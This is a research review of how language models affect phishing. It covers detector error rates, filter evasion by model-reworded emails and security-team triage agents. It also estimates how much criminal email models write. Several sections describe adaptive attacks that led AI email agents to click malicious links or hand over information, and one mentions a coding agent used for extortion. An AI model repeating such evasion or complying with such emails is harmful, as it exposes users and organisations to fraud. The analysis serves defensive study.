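With a false positive rate of 15.3%, Claude would still have a 5% chance of classifying all 18 legitimate emails correctly, so its result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as about 15%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, Claude would have needed to classify about 300 legitimate emails without an error, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. GPT-4o's two errors don't show that it was worse than Claude on legitimate mail, since a difference of two in 18 could easily be chance.

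The gap between 1% and 15% matters a lot in practice because most mail is legitimate. If a company receives 100,000 messages and 0.5% are phishing, it gets 500 phishing emails and 99,500 legitimate ones. A detector with a 97% detection rate catches 485 of the 500.

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 485 | about 100 | 83% |
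| 1% | 485 | 995 | 33%, or one in three |
| 15% | 485 | 14,925 | 3%, or about one in thirty |

The last column is the detector's precision. With detection rate D, false positive rate f and a share b of phishing among all messages, it is

precision = D × b / ( D × b + f × (1 − b) )

When the detection rate is already this high, lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate further. Catching every phishing email would add only 15 real alarms to the 485, while halving a 1% false positive rate would remove about 500 false alarms. Heiding and colleagues estimate that running a model costs less than a cent per email, but somebody has to deal with the alarms or accept the loss of legitimate mail.

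The share of phishing in the example is an assumption. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 1%, which would make about half the alarms real at a 1% false positive rate. A model placed behind an existing filter would receive a smaller share of phishing. If the filter had already removed 485 of the 500 phishing emails, the model would find 14 or 15 of the remaining 15 and still raise 995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seventy would be real. This assumes the model's error rates stay the same on the emails the filter missed, which may be the hardest to detect.

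### Emails reworded by models

Filters that judge an email by its wording have learnt from past phishing, so an operator who uses a model to reword an old email may get past them. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on three established filters (Gmail's, Proofpoint's and the open-source SpamAssassin) and several language models. GPT-4o reworded old phishing emails in two ways, one more elaborate than the other. The table shows how many phishing emails each detector missed.

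| Detector | Phishing emails | Missed: originals | Missed: simpler rewording | Missed: more elaborate rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 600 | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 600 | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 600 | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 400 | 8 | 39 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 400 | 11 | 58 | 124 |

Gmail's detection rate fell from 98% to 80.5%. The paper prints 83% for the second figure, but its counts add up to 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails only if Gmail caught 483 of the phishing emails. The language model Gemini 1.5 also did worse, missing 31% of the emails instead of 3%. Its detection rate fell more than that of any of the three filters on its own set of emails.

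These numbers probably overstate how much rewording alone would help an operator. The researchers sent the emails themselves, so Gmail couldn't use any information it might have had about the original senders and servers. A commercial filter that relies heavily on such information is weakened less when only the wording changes.

Training on reworded emails can also recover part of the lost accuracy. Afane and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on datasets that included phishing emails reworded by a language model. Their accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the best reached 94.4%. But a defender may face emails reworded differently from those in its training data.

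How much that matters is clearer from the 2025 review of model-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *SoK*, which includes a benchmark of ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. The researchers ran the detectors as released, without retraining. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

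The score is 1 for a perfect detector and around 0 for one that guesses. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written than on human-written material. SecureNet, the best on human-written emails, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor. As Chen and colleagues point out, the two kinds of material came from different collections, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model having written the text.

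Two narrower comparisons do hold the source material fixed. In the first, the researchers reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages by three methods. From one method to another, SecureNet's score dropped from 0.74 to 0.46 and that of another academic detector, ScamLLM, from 0.57 to 0.01, while SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42. In the second, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the emails. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, and a detector based on writing style caught 87.8%. Both had an MCC of 0.20 on that material, so the style-based detector must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail. A detector's result on one model's emails is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another's.

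Model-written phishing may be harder to catch partly because it resembles normal mail. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, compared the vocabulary of phishing and legitimate emails and found that model-written phishing was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. Chen and colleagues found that human-written phishing scored higher than human-written legitimate mail on every combination of persuasion techniques they report. In model-written emails, most of that difference disappeared or reversed, because models made the legitimate emails more persuasive too. As more employees write with models, polished, persuasive prose will become a less useful warning sign for detectors.

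For the same reason, recognising that a model wrote an email is a poor substitute for recognising phishing. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified model authorship less reliably than suspicious content. It identified authorship more reliably in text from the older GPT-3.5 than in text from newer models.

### What the test emails leave out

Many of the emails in these tests are old. The ordinary phishing that Heiding and colleagues used came partly from a 2007 collection, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers argue that Claude was not simply remembering, because it detected 81% of these emails and 100% of new ones. That is a fair point about the new emails, but Claude may still have remembered some of the old ones, in which case its detection rate on unfamiliar ordinary phishing would be below 81%.

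Testing on old legitimate mail can make a detector look better than it is. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and on legitimate emails that employees of the energy company Enron wrote between 1997 and 2001. It then tested them on phishing from 2015 to 2024 and on more Enron mail, from 2001 and 2002. Accuracy was 94.3%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have reached 83% on this mix, and a classifier could do much better than that by telling Enron's internal mail from everything else. When automated attacks altered the text of phishing emails that the classifiers had caught, between about 6% and 97% of the attempts evaded detection, depending on the attack and the classifier.

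Tests often use Enron's emails as examples of legitimate mail because companies rarely publish their own. The collection holds about 500,000 messages from 150 employees, mostly senior executives, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. Other tests use newsletters, online discussions or a few messages from the researchers' own inboxes. A company's current mail contains many messages that look much more like phishing than these do, such as real invoices, password resets and requests from new suppliers. A false positive rate measured on newsletters may therefore be far lower than the rate in an accounts department.

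Some collections also lack information that a working filter would use. One with 18,606 emails, described by Eskandarian and colleagues, contains only the body text. Without the sender's address and technical headers, a detector can't check whether an email that claims to be from a bank was sent from somewhere else. Tests on body text may therefore understate how well a complete system would do, especially against phishing emails that a model has reworded but that still come from the same suspicious source.

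Emails written for invented people avoid the problems of age and leakage, but nobody has ever received them, so we don't know whether they would have fooled anyone. The 51 emails that Heiding and colleagues sent to volunteers are a rare case where we know both whether recipients clicked and whether a model flagged the emails. 28 of them drew a click, according to the counts from the click experiment, and Claude flagged all 51. That is encouraging for defenders, although the emails came from one tool and went to people who expected marketing.

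### Models that manage an inbox

In all these tests, the detector only classified emails. Companies are now also letting models manage inboxes, with permission to answer messages, follow links or pass on information. An employee can still recognise a phishing email that a filter misses, but an email agent that is fooled may complete the attack itself. The net effect should therefore include any attacks that succeed only because the company adopted the model, as well as the phishing the model stops.

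Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how strongly an agent's judgement is affected by its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what role to play and what to prioritise. Eleven models each judged 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under ten system prompts, making 220,000 decisions in total about whether to go ahead with the link in an email or block it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text of the emails, and the links in the phishing emails came from lists of real malicious addresses.

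GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another. Averaged over all models, a prompt that put security first let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. A prompt that put efficiency first let through 55% of phishing emails and blocked 26% of legitimate ones.

The prompt partly sets the cut-off for how suspicious an email must be before the model flags it. Over the six basic prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing on average but blocked 81.2% of legitimate mail. With its best prompt, it caught 90.9% and blocked 7.1%. For Haiku, at least, this looks like a small loss of detection in exchange for far fewer false alarms, though Litvak treats the lower detection rate of strong models under more specific prompts as a paradox. A better prompt can also do more than move the cut-off, since GPT-4o-mini improved on both measures,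 going from 32.8% detection and 15.1% false positives to 93.7% and 3.8%.

Here are five of the models with their best prompts, applied to the company with 100,000 messages and 500 phishing emails:

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Phishing caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.7% | 5.0% | 484 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.4% | 7.6% | 482 | 7,562 | 6% |
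| GPT-5.2 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 467 | 1,990 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 4.6% | 451 | 4,577 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 0.6% | 410 | 597 | 41% |

Grok ranks first on Litvak's overall score. A company that cares most about avoiding false alarms on legitimate mail might prefer GPT-5.2, which would raise about 3,000 fewer of them than Grok but miss about 17 more phishing emails.

Even these false positive rates depend on an unusual feature of the test emails. In 98.4% of the legitimate ones, the link led to the sender's own domain, and some of the best prompts told the model to check for that. Real colleagues also send links to Google Docs and Zoom meetings, so Litvak wrote 100 more legitimate emails whose links led to other domains. With a prompt built around the domain check, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of these and Grok blocked 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% of the original legitimate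 emails. GPT-4o-mini also detected only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails in the benchmark that pass the check.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested newer models and let the attack adapt to them. The researchers counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported it, archived it, ignored it or unsubscribed. The agent could also reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. The researchers counted it as complying if it clicked, gave information or drafted an unsafe reply.

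All six agents in the main test detected every phishing email from old public collections and complied with none. The researchers then had other models improve the attacks over several rounds, using each agent's reactions as feedback. Against these adapted attacks, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often missed the phishing and often complied. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 also missed many emails but complied less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were hardly affected. Across 180 adapted phishing emails, the agents failed to detect 51 and complied with 21.

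Tan and colleagues also used what they learnt from these attacks to build a general one, which they didn't tune further to any particular agent. Of nine additional agents, four detected fewer than 10% of its emails and complied with more than 45%. GPT-5.4 detected 25% and complied with 17%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had withstood the attack tuned to it, detected 67% and complied with 8%. An agent's perfect score on old phishing evidently doesn't predict how well it will do against an operator who can observe its reactions and try again.

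Claude Sonnet 5 has the best result. It detected every email from the attacks tuned to each of the six agents and never complied. However, it also set aside a lot of legitimate mail. Tan and colleagues combine their measures in a susceptibility score,

0.5 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × (1 − F₁)

where D is the detection rate, C the compliance rate, and F₁ the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision. With D at 1 and C at 0, Sonnet's average score of 0.037 comes entirely from the last term, which puts F₁ at about 0.81 and precision at about 0.69. Roughly three in ten of the emails that Sonnet set aside were therefore legitimate. Since each test held about as many legitimate emails as phishing ones, Sonnet must have set aside nearly half of the legitimate ones.

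This score differs from a filter's false positive rate because it treats archiving a routine notice, which is often the right thing to do, the same as wrongly ignoring a customer's question. The same definition may inflate the agents' results on the old collections, where archiving an irrelevant message counts as detecting it.

The published rates imply that many of the individual comparisons used only about a dozen phishing emails. For Sonnet, no misses in six such batches would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, if the emails were independent. All the emails were synthetic single messages, and the agents chose actions and drafted replies but didn't carry anything out. The tests therefore measure how readily an agent can be misled, not how often a phishing operator would gain from it.

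## Defences in use: filters, security teams and staff

A model that detects phishing well in a test helps a company only if it runs in the company's filters or its analysts' tools and people act on what it finds. The evidence on defences in use is strongest for security teams, because Microsoft has run randomised trials of its own products. Most figures on filters come from the companies that sell them. For staff, the best experiment found that training barely reduces clicks on phishing links.

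### Filters

Czybik and colleagues checked whether the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system would have stopped their emails. The systems flagged 1 of 3,949. The wording does not seem to have triggered them, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The check is much weaker evidence about real attacks. For the main experiment, the university had added the sending server to its filter's list of trusted senders, and Czybik and colleagues don't explain whether the check ran without that exemption. The links led to a harmless training page, so a system that opened them would have found nothing malicious. The researchers give no false positive rate for the two systems. They add that a filter could have caught their campaign by its sender names, once someone had noticed the pattern.

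*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed phishing simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. In each of two months, a misconfigured exemption for test emails led Microsoft's Office 365 to quarantine nearly all of the emails to one group of roughly 1,000 employees, almost the opposite of the previous experiment's result. In some early campaigns, Microsoft's systems also opened the links automatically, and the researchers had to remove those visits from the click counts.

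These emails were probably easier to stop than the ones in Braunschweig. Large groups of employees received the same text, and it was sent from Proofpoint's simulation platform, whose test emails other filters may recognise. The two results therefore can't show how much tailoring by a model helps an email get through. Measuring this would require sending the same set of tailored and generic emails from unfamiliar servers through several filters with no exemptions.

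The large mail providers report much better results, but they measured these themselves. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Bulk spam probably makes up most of that total. If a million unwanted messages included 1,000 spear phishing emails, a filter could miss all of them and still block 99.9%.

In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024), Google credits a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam than before. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. The 20% figure covers spam in general, and the fall in reports could partly reflect other new filters, fewer scams sent or less reporting by users.

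Cohen (2025) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* that Microsoft's language-based phishing filter had blocked a million emails a day since April 2025 with 99.9998% accuracy. The announcement doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of blocked emails that were phishing, the filter wrongly blocks about two emails a day. That would be excellent, but it wouldn't show how many phishing emails the filter misses.

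Comparisons between vendors tend to favour whoever publishes them. *Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking* (Microsoft, 2026) compares Microsoft's filter with rival products every quarter. According to a trade report, *Microsoft releases one year of email security benchmark data* (Portal ERP, 2026), the closest rival among mail gateways, which check messages before they reach the mail provider, missed 2.5 times as many serious threats as Microsoft. In 696 assessments at customers between July 2025 and April 2026, Proofpoint, which sells such a gateway, found that a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft.

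Both findings could be true. Proofpoint's percentage is a share of the threats Proofpoint caught, so it leaves out anything Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed. Proofpoint also points out that a gateway in front of Microsoft's filter removes threats before Microsoft can count them. A neutral comparison would need a third party to decide which emails were malicious. Neither company's figures show how much its language models contribute.

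### Security teams

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono works for Microsoft, and the paper doesn't name the model inside the product. 167 outside security analysts each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. 52 analysts worked without the agent, and 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. Another 59 got the same order but didn't know that AI had chosen it.

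Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. About 83% of that gain comes from analysts not having to open reports that the product classifies as harmless and closes. In the trial, analysts saw all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened if the agent had closed those reports.

The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues. Only 11 of those were malicious, so the perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 76%. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, the agent's detection rate and precision were each about 80%. At those rates, the gain falls to 5.0.

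Analysts who find more malicious emails per minute with the agent's help may still find fewer in total. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Bono's collection. With a detection rate and precision of 80%, the agent would pass 120 emails to the analysts, 96 of them malicious, and close the other 24 malicious ones without an analyst seeing them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails it had flagged, so they would find about 84. Analysts working alone found 79% of malicious emails, so they would find about 95, but they would have to read all 1,000 reports.

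After adjusting for experience, the difference in the share found could be due to chance. The agent's value therefore depends mostly on how short of time a team is. A team that can read only half its reports would find about 47 malicious emails without the agent, and would gain a lot from using it. A team that already reads every report would save many hours with the agent but might miss slightly more malicious emails.

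Bono also tested how analysts react when the agent is wrong, by planting errors with plausible explanations.

| The agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Saw the verdict | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | Flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly passed a legitimate email | Passed it | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly flagged a legitimate email | Flagged it | 54% | 48% |
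| Wrongly passed a malicious email | Passed it | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong all-clear missed the malicious email almost three times as often as analysts who worked alone (about 26 of 56 people, compared with about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Bono treats this as a reason to let the agent close reports by itself, since analysts mostly agree with its all-clears. But in the same data, analysts who hadn't seen the agent's verdict caught 83% of the planted misses, so a team could instead give its analysts a random sample of the closed reports with the verdicts hidden. That would catch some of the agent's errors and show how often it makes them.

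The analysts who worked alone flagged 35% of legitimate emails, which is probably more than they would at work. The trial awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a legitimate one, which encouraged analysts to flag emails they were unsure about. The extra flags make the agent's advantage in precision look larger than it would be in an ordinary team.

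Unaided analysts also differ greatly from one another. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts sorted the same queue of security alerts and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them. The alerts were not specifically about phishing. A trial with few analysts could make the same tool look excellent or useless, depending on who was in the comparison group.

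*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examines what happens in working security teams, which trials with paid participants can't show. It compares the change in incident resolution time at 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with the change at 88 similar organisations that had not. The records cover 95,522 incidents of all kinds.

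The adopters showed no clear difference from the comparison group in the first two months after adoption, but from the third month they resolved incidents 30% faster. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from almost nothing to about 51%. The researchers, all at Microsoft, warn that the assistant may not be the cause. An organisation may buy it in the same month that it hires more analysts, and the organisations that expect to benefit most are the most likely to buy it. The study measured only speed, so it can't show whether the faster teams made more mistakes.

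Users' estimates of how much time they save can't replace measurements. In a Microsoft (2024) trial of 149 security novices, those with an AI assistant were 44% more accurate on multiple-choice questions and 26% faster at the same quality. They thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the measured saving was about 5 minutes.

Software can still limit the damage after an operator gets into an account. Microsoft (2026), in *Detect and disrupt AI-themed attacks with Microsoft Defender*, reports that each month its automatic system contains more than 81,000 compromised accounts and disrupts more than 45,000 attacks in which the operator places a fake page between the victim and the real login. Such attacks can defeat some kinds of multi-factor authentication. In one case, the system stopped a business email compromise within four minutes, before the intruder could redirect anyone's salary.

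These are Microsoft's own counts, and they don't include accounts the system failed to contain, so we can't calculate a success rate. The system links unusual logins with other activity, so it works however well the original email was written. Microsoft doesn't attribute the results to a language model.

### Staff

The experiment at UC San Diego Health tested the usual way of training staff. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. Those who clicked saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training, depending on their randomly assigned group.

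Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. Ho and colleagues give the difference as 1.7 percentage points, which is statistically significant but amounts to only 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 employees who receive an email. The choice of email mattered far more than training. Click rates ranged from under 2% for an email about an Outlook password to 31% for one about vacation policy, where training made almost no difference.

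The training may have failed mainly because few people looked at it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given one but did not complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because completing a static page of advice was not associated with lower odds of clicking.

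The design also trains too few employees, and possibly the wrong ones. Only those who click receive the training, about 10% in a typical simulation, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the study. A language model could write better training material, but that alone would do little for employees who close the page immediately. The compulsory yearly security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

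Help at the moment of decision might work better. In *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet had 207 people classify real emails from a university in a simulated inbox. Without help, people were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With technical findings about each email, such as the age of the sender's domain, they were right 77% of the time. When a language model combined those findings into a verdict and a short explanation, they were right 98% of the time.

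The participants who saw the model's verdict flagged 99.1% of the phishing and 2.9% of the legitimate emails. The paper summarises such results with d′, a measure of how well people tell two kinds of email apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate, and z converts each rate into a score on the normal distribution. The two rates give a d′ of about 4.3, which matches the paper's text, although the value in one of its tables is 2.475. Without help, d′ was close to zero.

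It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Participants also saw the verdict, and anyone who copied an accurate verdict would have scored near 98% too. Bono's planted errors show that even professionals often follow a wrong all-clear, but Stavrakas and colleagues planted none. People working without help also flagged half of the legitimate emails, which would be impractical in a real inbox. The study shows that people can use a good verdict when classifying emails is their only task. It remains to be tested whether they would read the verdict on a busy day and then not click. In *SoK*, Chen and colleagues similarly criticise user studies in general for often measuring whether people recognise phishing rather than whether they avoid doing what the operator wants.

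### Passwords and reports as outcomes

In the lateral phishing experiment, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, found a ratio of about half in its own simulations, but only about a third in the health sector. The lower figure suggests that the ratio varies and that counting clicks isn't enough for comparing emails.

The largest recent dataset comes from Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* (2026) starts from 2.47 million simulated attacks but bases its findings on the 648 organisations (123,692 users) with a full year of records. On their first simulation, 1.57% of users gave away their credentials, or about eight people in a company of 500. By the end of the year, users reported suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them.

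Pistachio argues that a falling click rate can be misleading, because staff may only have learnt to recognise the same few templates. Like the company, Townsend (2026) concludes from the data, in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, that organisations should also measure leaked credentials and reports. The argument is sound, but the data can't show that Pistachio's training works, because the company describes no untrained control group and the difficulty of its tests changed during the year. Clicks and leaks peaked at about six months. Users were then receiving more simulations and the highest share of hard ones, according to Pistachio's *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), so easier tests could explain part of the later fall. Organisations that stayed for a full year may also have been more committed than those that left.

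Sophos, a security company, uses the number of employees who report as its main measure for its own staff. A single early report can be enough to protect the other recipients. If each of n recipients reports an email with probability r, and they decide independently, the chance that the security team receives at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the Central European manufacturer, 9% of staff reported the email written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that rate, an email sent to 20 people has an 85% chance of being reported at least once, compared with 9% for an email sent to one person. Reporting is therefore a much better defence against generic phishing than against spear phishing.

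Language models may weaken staff reporting as a defence by making it easier to send each employee a different email. A report about one of those emails helps analysts find the others only if the emails share something besides their text, such as a server, a domain or, as in Braunschweig, a set of sender names. The report must also reach an analyst before someone else clicks, so faster triage makes reporting more valuable. A good experiment would therefore record the number of reports and passwords entered, and the time of the first of each.

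### From buying a tool to acting on it

How much a tool helps defenders overall depends on how well it works, how many organisations have it and how often they act on its warnings. Suppose a tool could prevent half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against a company if staff followed every warning. If 40% of companies had it and acted on 60% of its warnings, it would prevent roughly 12% of such attacks overall, assuming that all companies face the same number and that every warning matters equally.

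None of these studies measures how many organisations have such tools, but several show that organisations do not always benefit from the defences they have. Bono and colleagues found no clear gain in the first two months after adoption, even though they left out organisations that had used the assistant fewer than 200 times. They suggest that teams need time to fit it into their work. At UC San Diego Health, on average, 16% of employees were overdue with their compulsory yearly training.

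Filters are the easiest defence to adopt. When Google adds a language model to Gmail, users don't have to install anything or learn a new procedure, but a company has to buy a triage agent and connect it to its email. The trials measured the agent's value by the analyst time it saved, and a small firm with no analysts has none to save. The firm could let the agent handle reports alone, but then nobody would check the malicious emails that the agent wrongly closed.

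## What observed attacks show about criminals' use of language models

Several security companies have tried to measure how many phishing operators use language models by looking for signs of the models in the phishing emails they collect. Their estimates for early 2025 range from under 5% to more than 80%.

### How much phishing is written with models

The highest estimate comes from KnowBe4 (2025), which sells email security and staff training. It announced that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 "exhibited some use of AI". The announcement doesn't define "some use", so the phrase could cover an email that a model wrote entirely, one whose grammar a model corrected, or one with machine-written filler in an attachment, which KnowBe4 found in a ransomware attack.

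KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) found some use of AI in 73.8% of all phishing emails in 2024, and in 90.9% of "polymorphic" ones, which are almost identical to others in the same campaign but differ in small details. The variations it lists include swapped logos, changed link addresses and random characters in the subject line, all of which a simple script can produce. If KnowBe4 treated variation as a sign of AI, its estimates would include emails made without a language model.

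The company's figures also don't fit together well. It put the share of 2024 attacks with polymorphic features at 76.4%, but the monthly chart in the same report never rises above 74.3% and averages 57%. The later series quoted in Paubox's *86% of phishing campaigns now use AI as attacks expand beyond email* puts AI use in 2024 at 80%, compared with 73.8% in the earlier one. The later series may count campaigns rather than emails, in which case we can't join the two into one trend. By April 2026, KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) described 85.8% of attacks as "AI driven", which sounds like much more than "some use".

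The 2025 threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, probably repeats KnowBe4's estimate rather than independently confirming it. According to the passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, "reportedly over 80%" of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. KnowBe4's estimate covers the same months. Elsewhere ENISA made the broader claim that AI was used in more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide, which would include phone calls and text messages. KnowBe4 then quoted that claim in a blog post, *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*. Readers who see the figure in both places could easily mistake it for two independent measurements.

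*Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)*, from Hoxhunt, another training company, puts the share far lower, at under 5% in each of the first eleven months of 2025 (Baker and Cartier, 2026). The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

Hoxhunt's analysts studied samples of emails that had passed companies' filters and that employees had reported. They looked for visible signs of AI, such as polished formal language, emojis beside the requested action and boxes with rounded corners, and for tidy descriptive comments in the code of the email or the linked page. A short plain-text request for a payment has few of these signs even if a model wrote it, so the method probably misses much of the AI-written text in business email compromise. It can also mistake human-written emails for AI-written ones, because people write polished emails too.

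The December jump may reflect the spread of a few templates more than thousands of operators changing their methods. The most common signs came from generic templates that impersonated many organisations. If a popular phishing kit included such a template, every email sent with it would count as AI-assisted, even if only one person had used a model. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones, although its 4% matched earlier months.

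The best-documented estimate lies between these two. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of spam and fraud emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They estimate that models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in April 2025.

Nobody can look at a single email and know for certain who wrote it. The researchers' solution was to use emails from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as examples of human writing. Any of those emails that a detector attributes to a model is almost certainly an error, which gives the detector's false positive rate on real malicious mail. They also had models write emails, to see how many of those the detectors would recognise. Suppose a detector flags a share q of today's emails, F of the pre-ChatGPT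 emails and T of the emails known to be model-written. The share that models really wrote is then

(q − F) / (T − F)

For example, if a detector flags 15% of current emails and recognises 80% of model-written ones, the true share is about 18% when the false positive rate is 1%, but only 7% when it is 10%. A low estimate, such as the 14% for business email compromise, therefore depends heavily on a low false positive rate. Hao and colleagues tried three detectors and based their figures on the most precise one, which is why they call their estimates conservative.

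The old emails are a less certain guide to human writing in 2025, because people may have picked up phrases from reading model-written text. That would make F higher than it was in 2022. The sample also leaves out emails that Barracuda failed to detect. If model-written emails get past filters more often than human-written ones, as the rewording tests suggest they might, the true shares are higher.

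| Estimate | Emails examined | Evidence of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, September 2024 to February 2025 | Phishing that its filter analysed | "Some use of AI", undefined | 82.6% |
| Hoxhunt, January to November 2025 | Phishing that passed filters and that staff reported | Visible style and comments in the code | under 5% |
| Hao and colleagues, April 2025 | Spam that Barracuda detected | Wording, checked against pre-ChatGPT emails | at least 51% |
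| Hao and colleagues, April 2025 | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected | The same | at least 14% |

Each estimate applies a different test to a different set of emails, so they don't strictly contradict one another. The last two rows are the most informative to compare because the same researchers used the same method for both. Operators seem to have used models much more for bulk mail than for targeted fraud, which does more damage per message. The 51% is a figure for spam, most of which is unwanted advertising rather than phishing.

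A comparison with legitimate email would make these numbers easier to interpret. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT upended email* describes a detector the company built to estimate how much email of any kind AI writes. If models also wrote 14% of ordinary business emails in April 2025, criminals would have been using them about as often as everyone else.

### What operators use the models for

A high share of model-written phishing would show that operators find models useful, but not that their attacks succeed more often. An operator who already writes adequate English may use a model only to save a few minutes.

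The content of the emails suggests modest changes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the model-written emails as more formal and grammatical than the human-written ones, but no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which worked best. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies, and that this makes spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing. That is plausible, but the study measured whether a model or a person wrote the emails, not how many got through or how many people they fooled.

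Tailoring seems to have been less common. Baker and Cartier describe the AI-assisted emails as mass campaigns rather than individual spear phishing. They also found many emails in which automatic personalisation had failed, leaving a placeholder where the victim's details belonged. These failures didn't become rarer during 2025, and they conclude that operators' AI could not yet personalise emails reliably. But unfilled placeholders are a fault of ordinary mail-merge software. An email that a model had tailored successfully would contain no placeholder, and Hoxhunt's analysts might not have recognised it as AI-assisted.

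Model developers have a different view of misuse because they can see what people ask their models to do. The best-known cases they report are mostly not about phishing emails. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from Anthropic. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in one month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In the second case, which Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

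These cases are good evidence that models can greatly help some attackers, including one with little skill. But in Jackson and colleagues' account, the models helped mainly with finding weaknesses, moving through networks and stealing data, so we learn little from these cases about whether a better-written email fools more employees.

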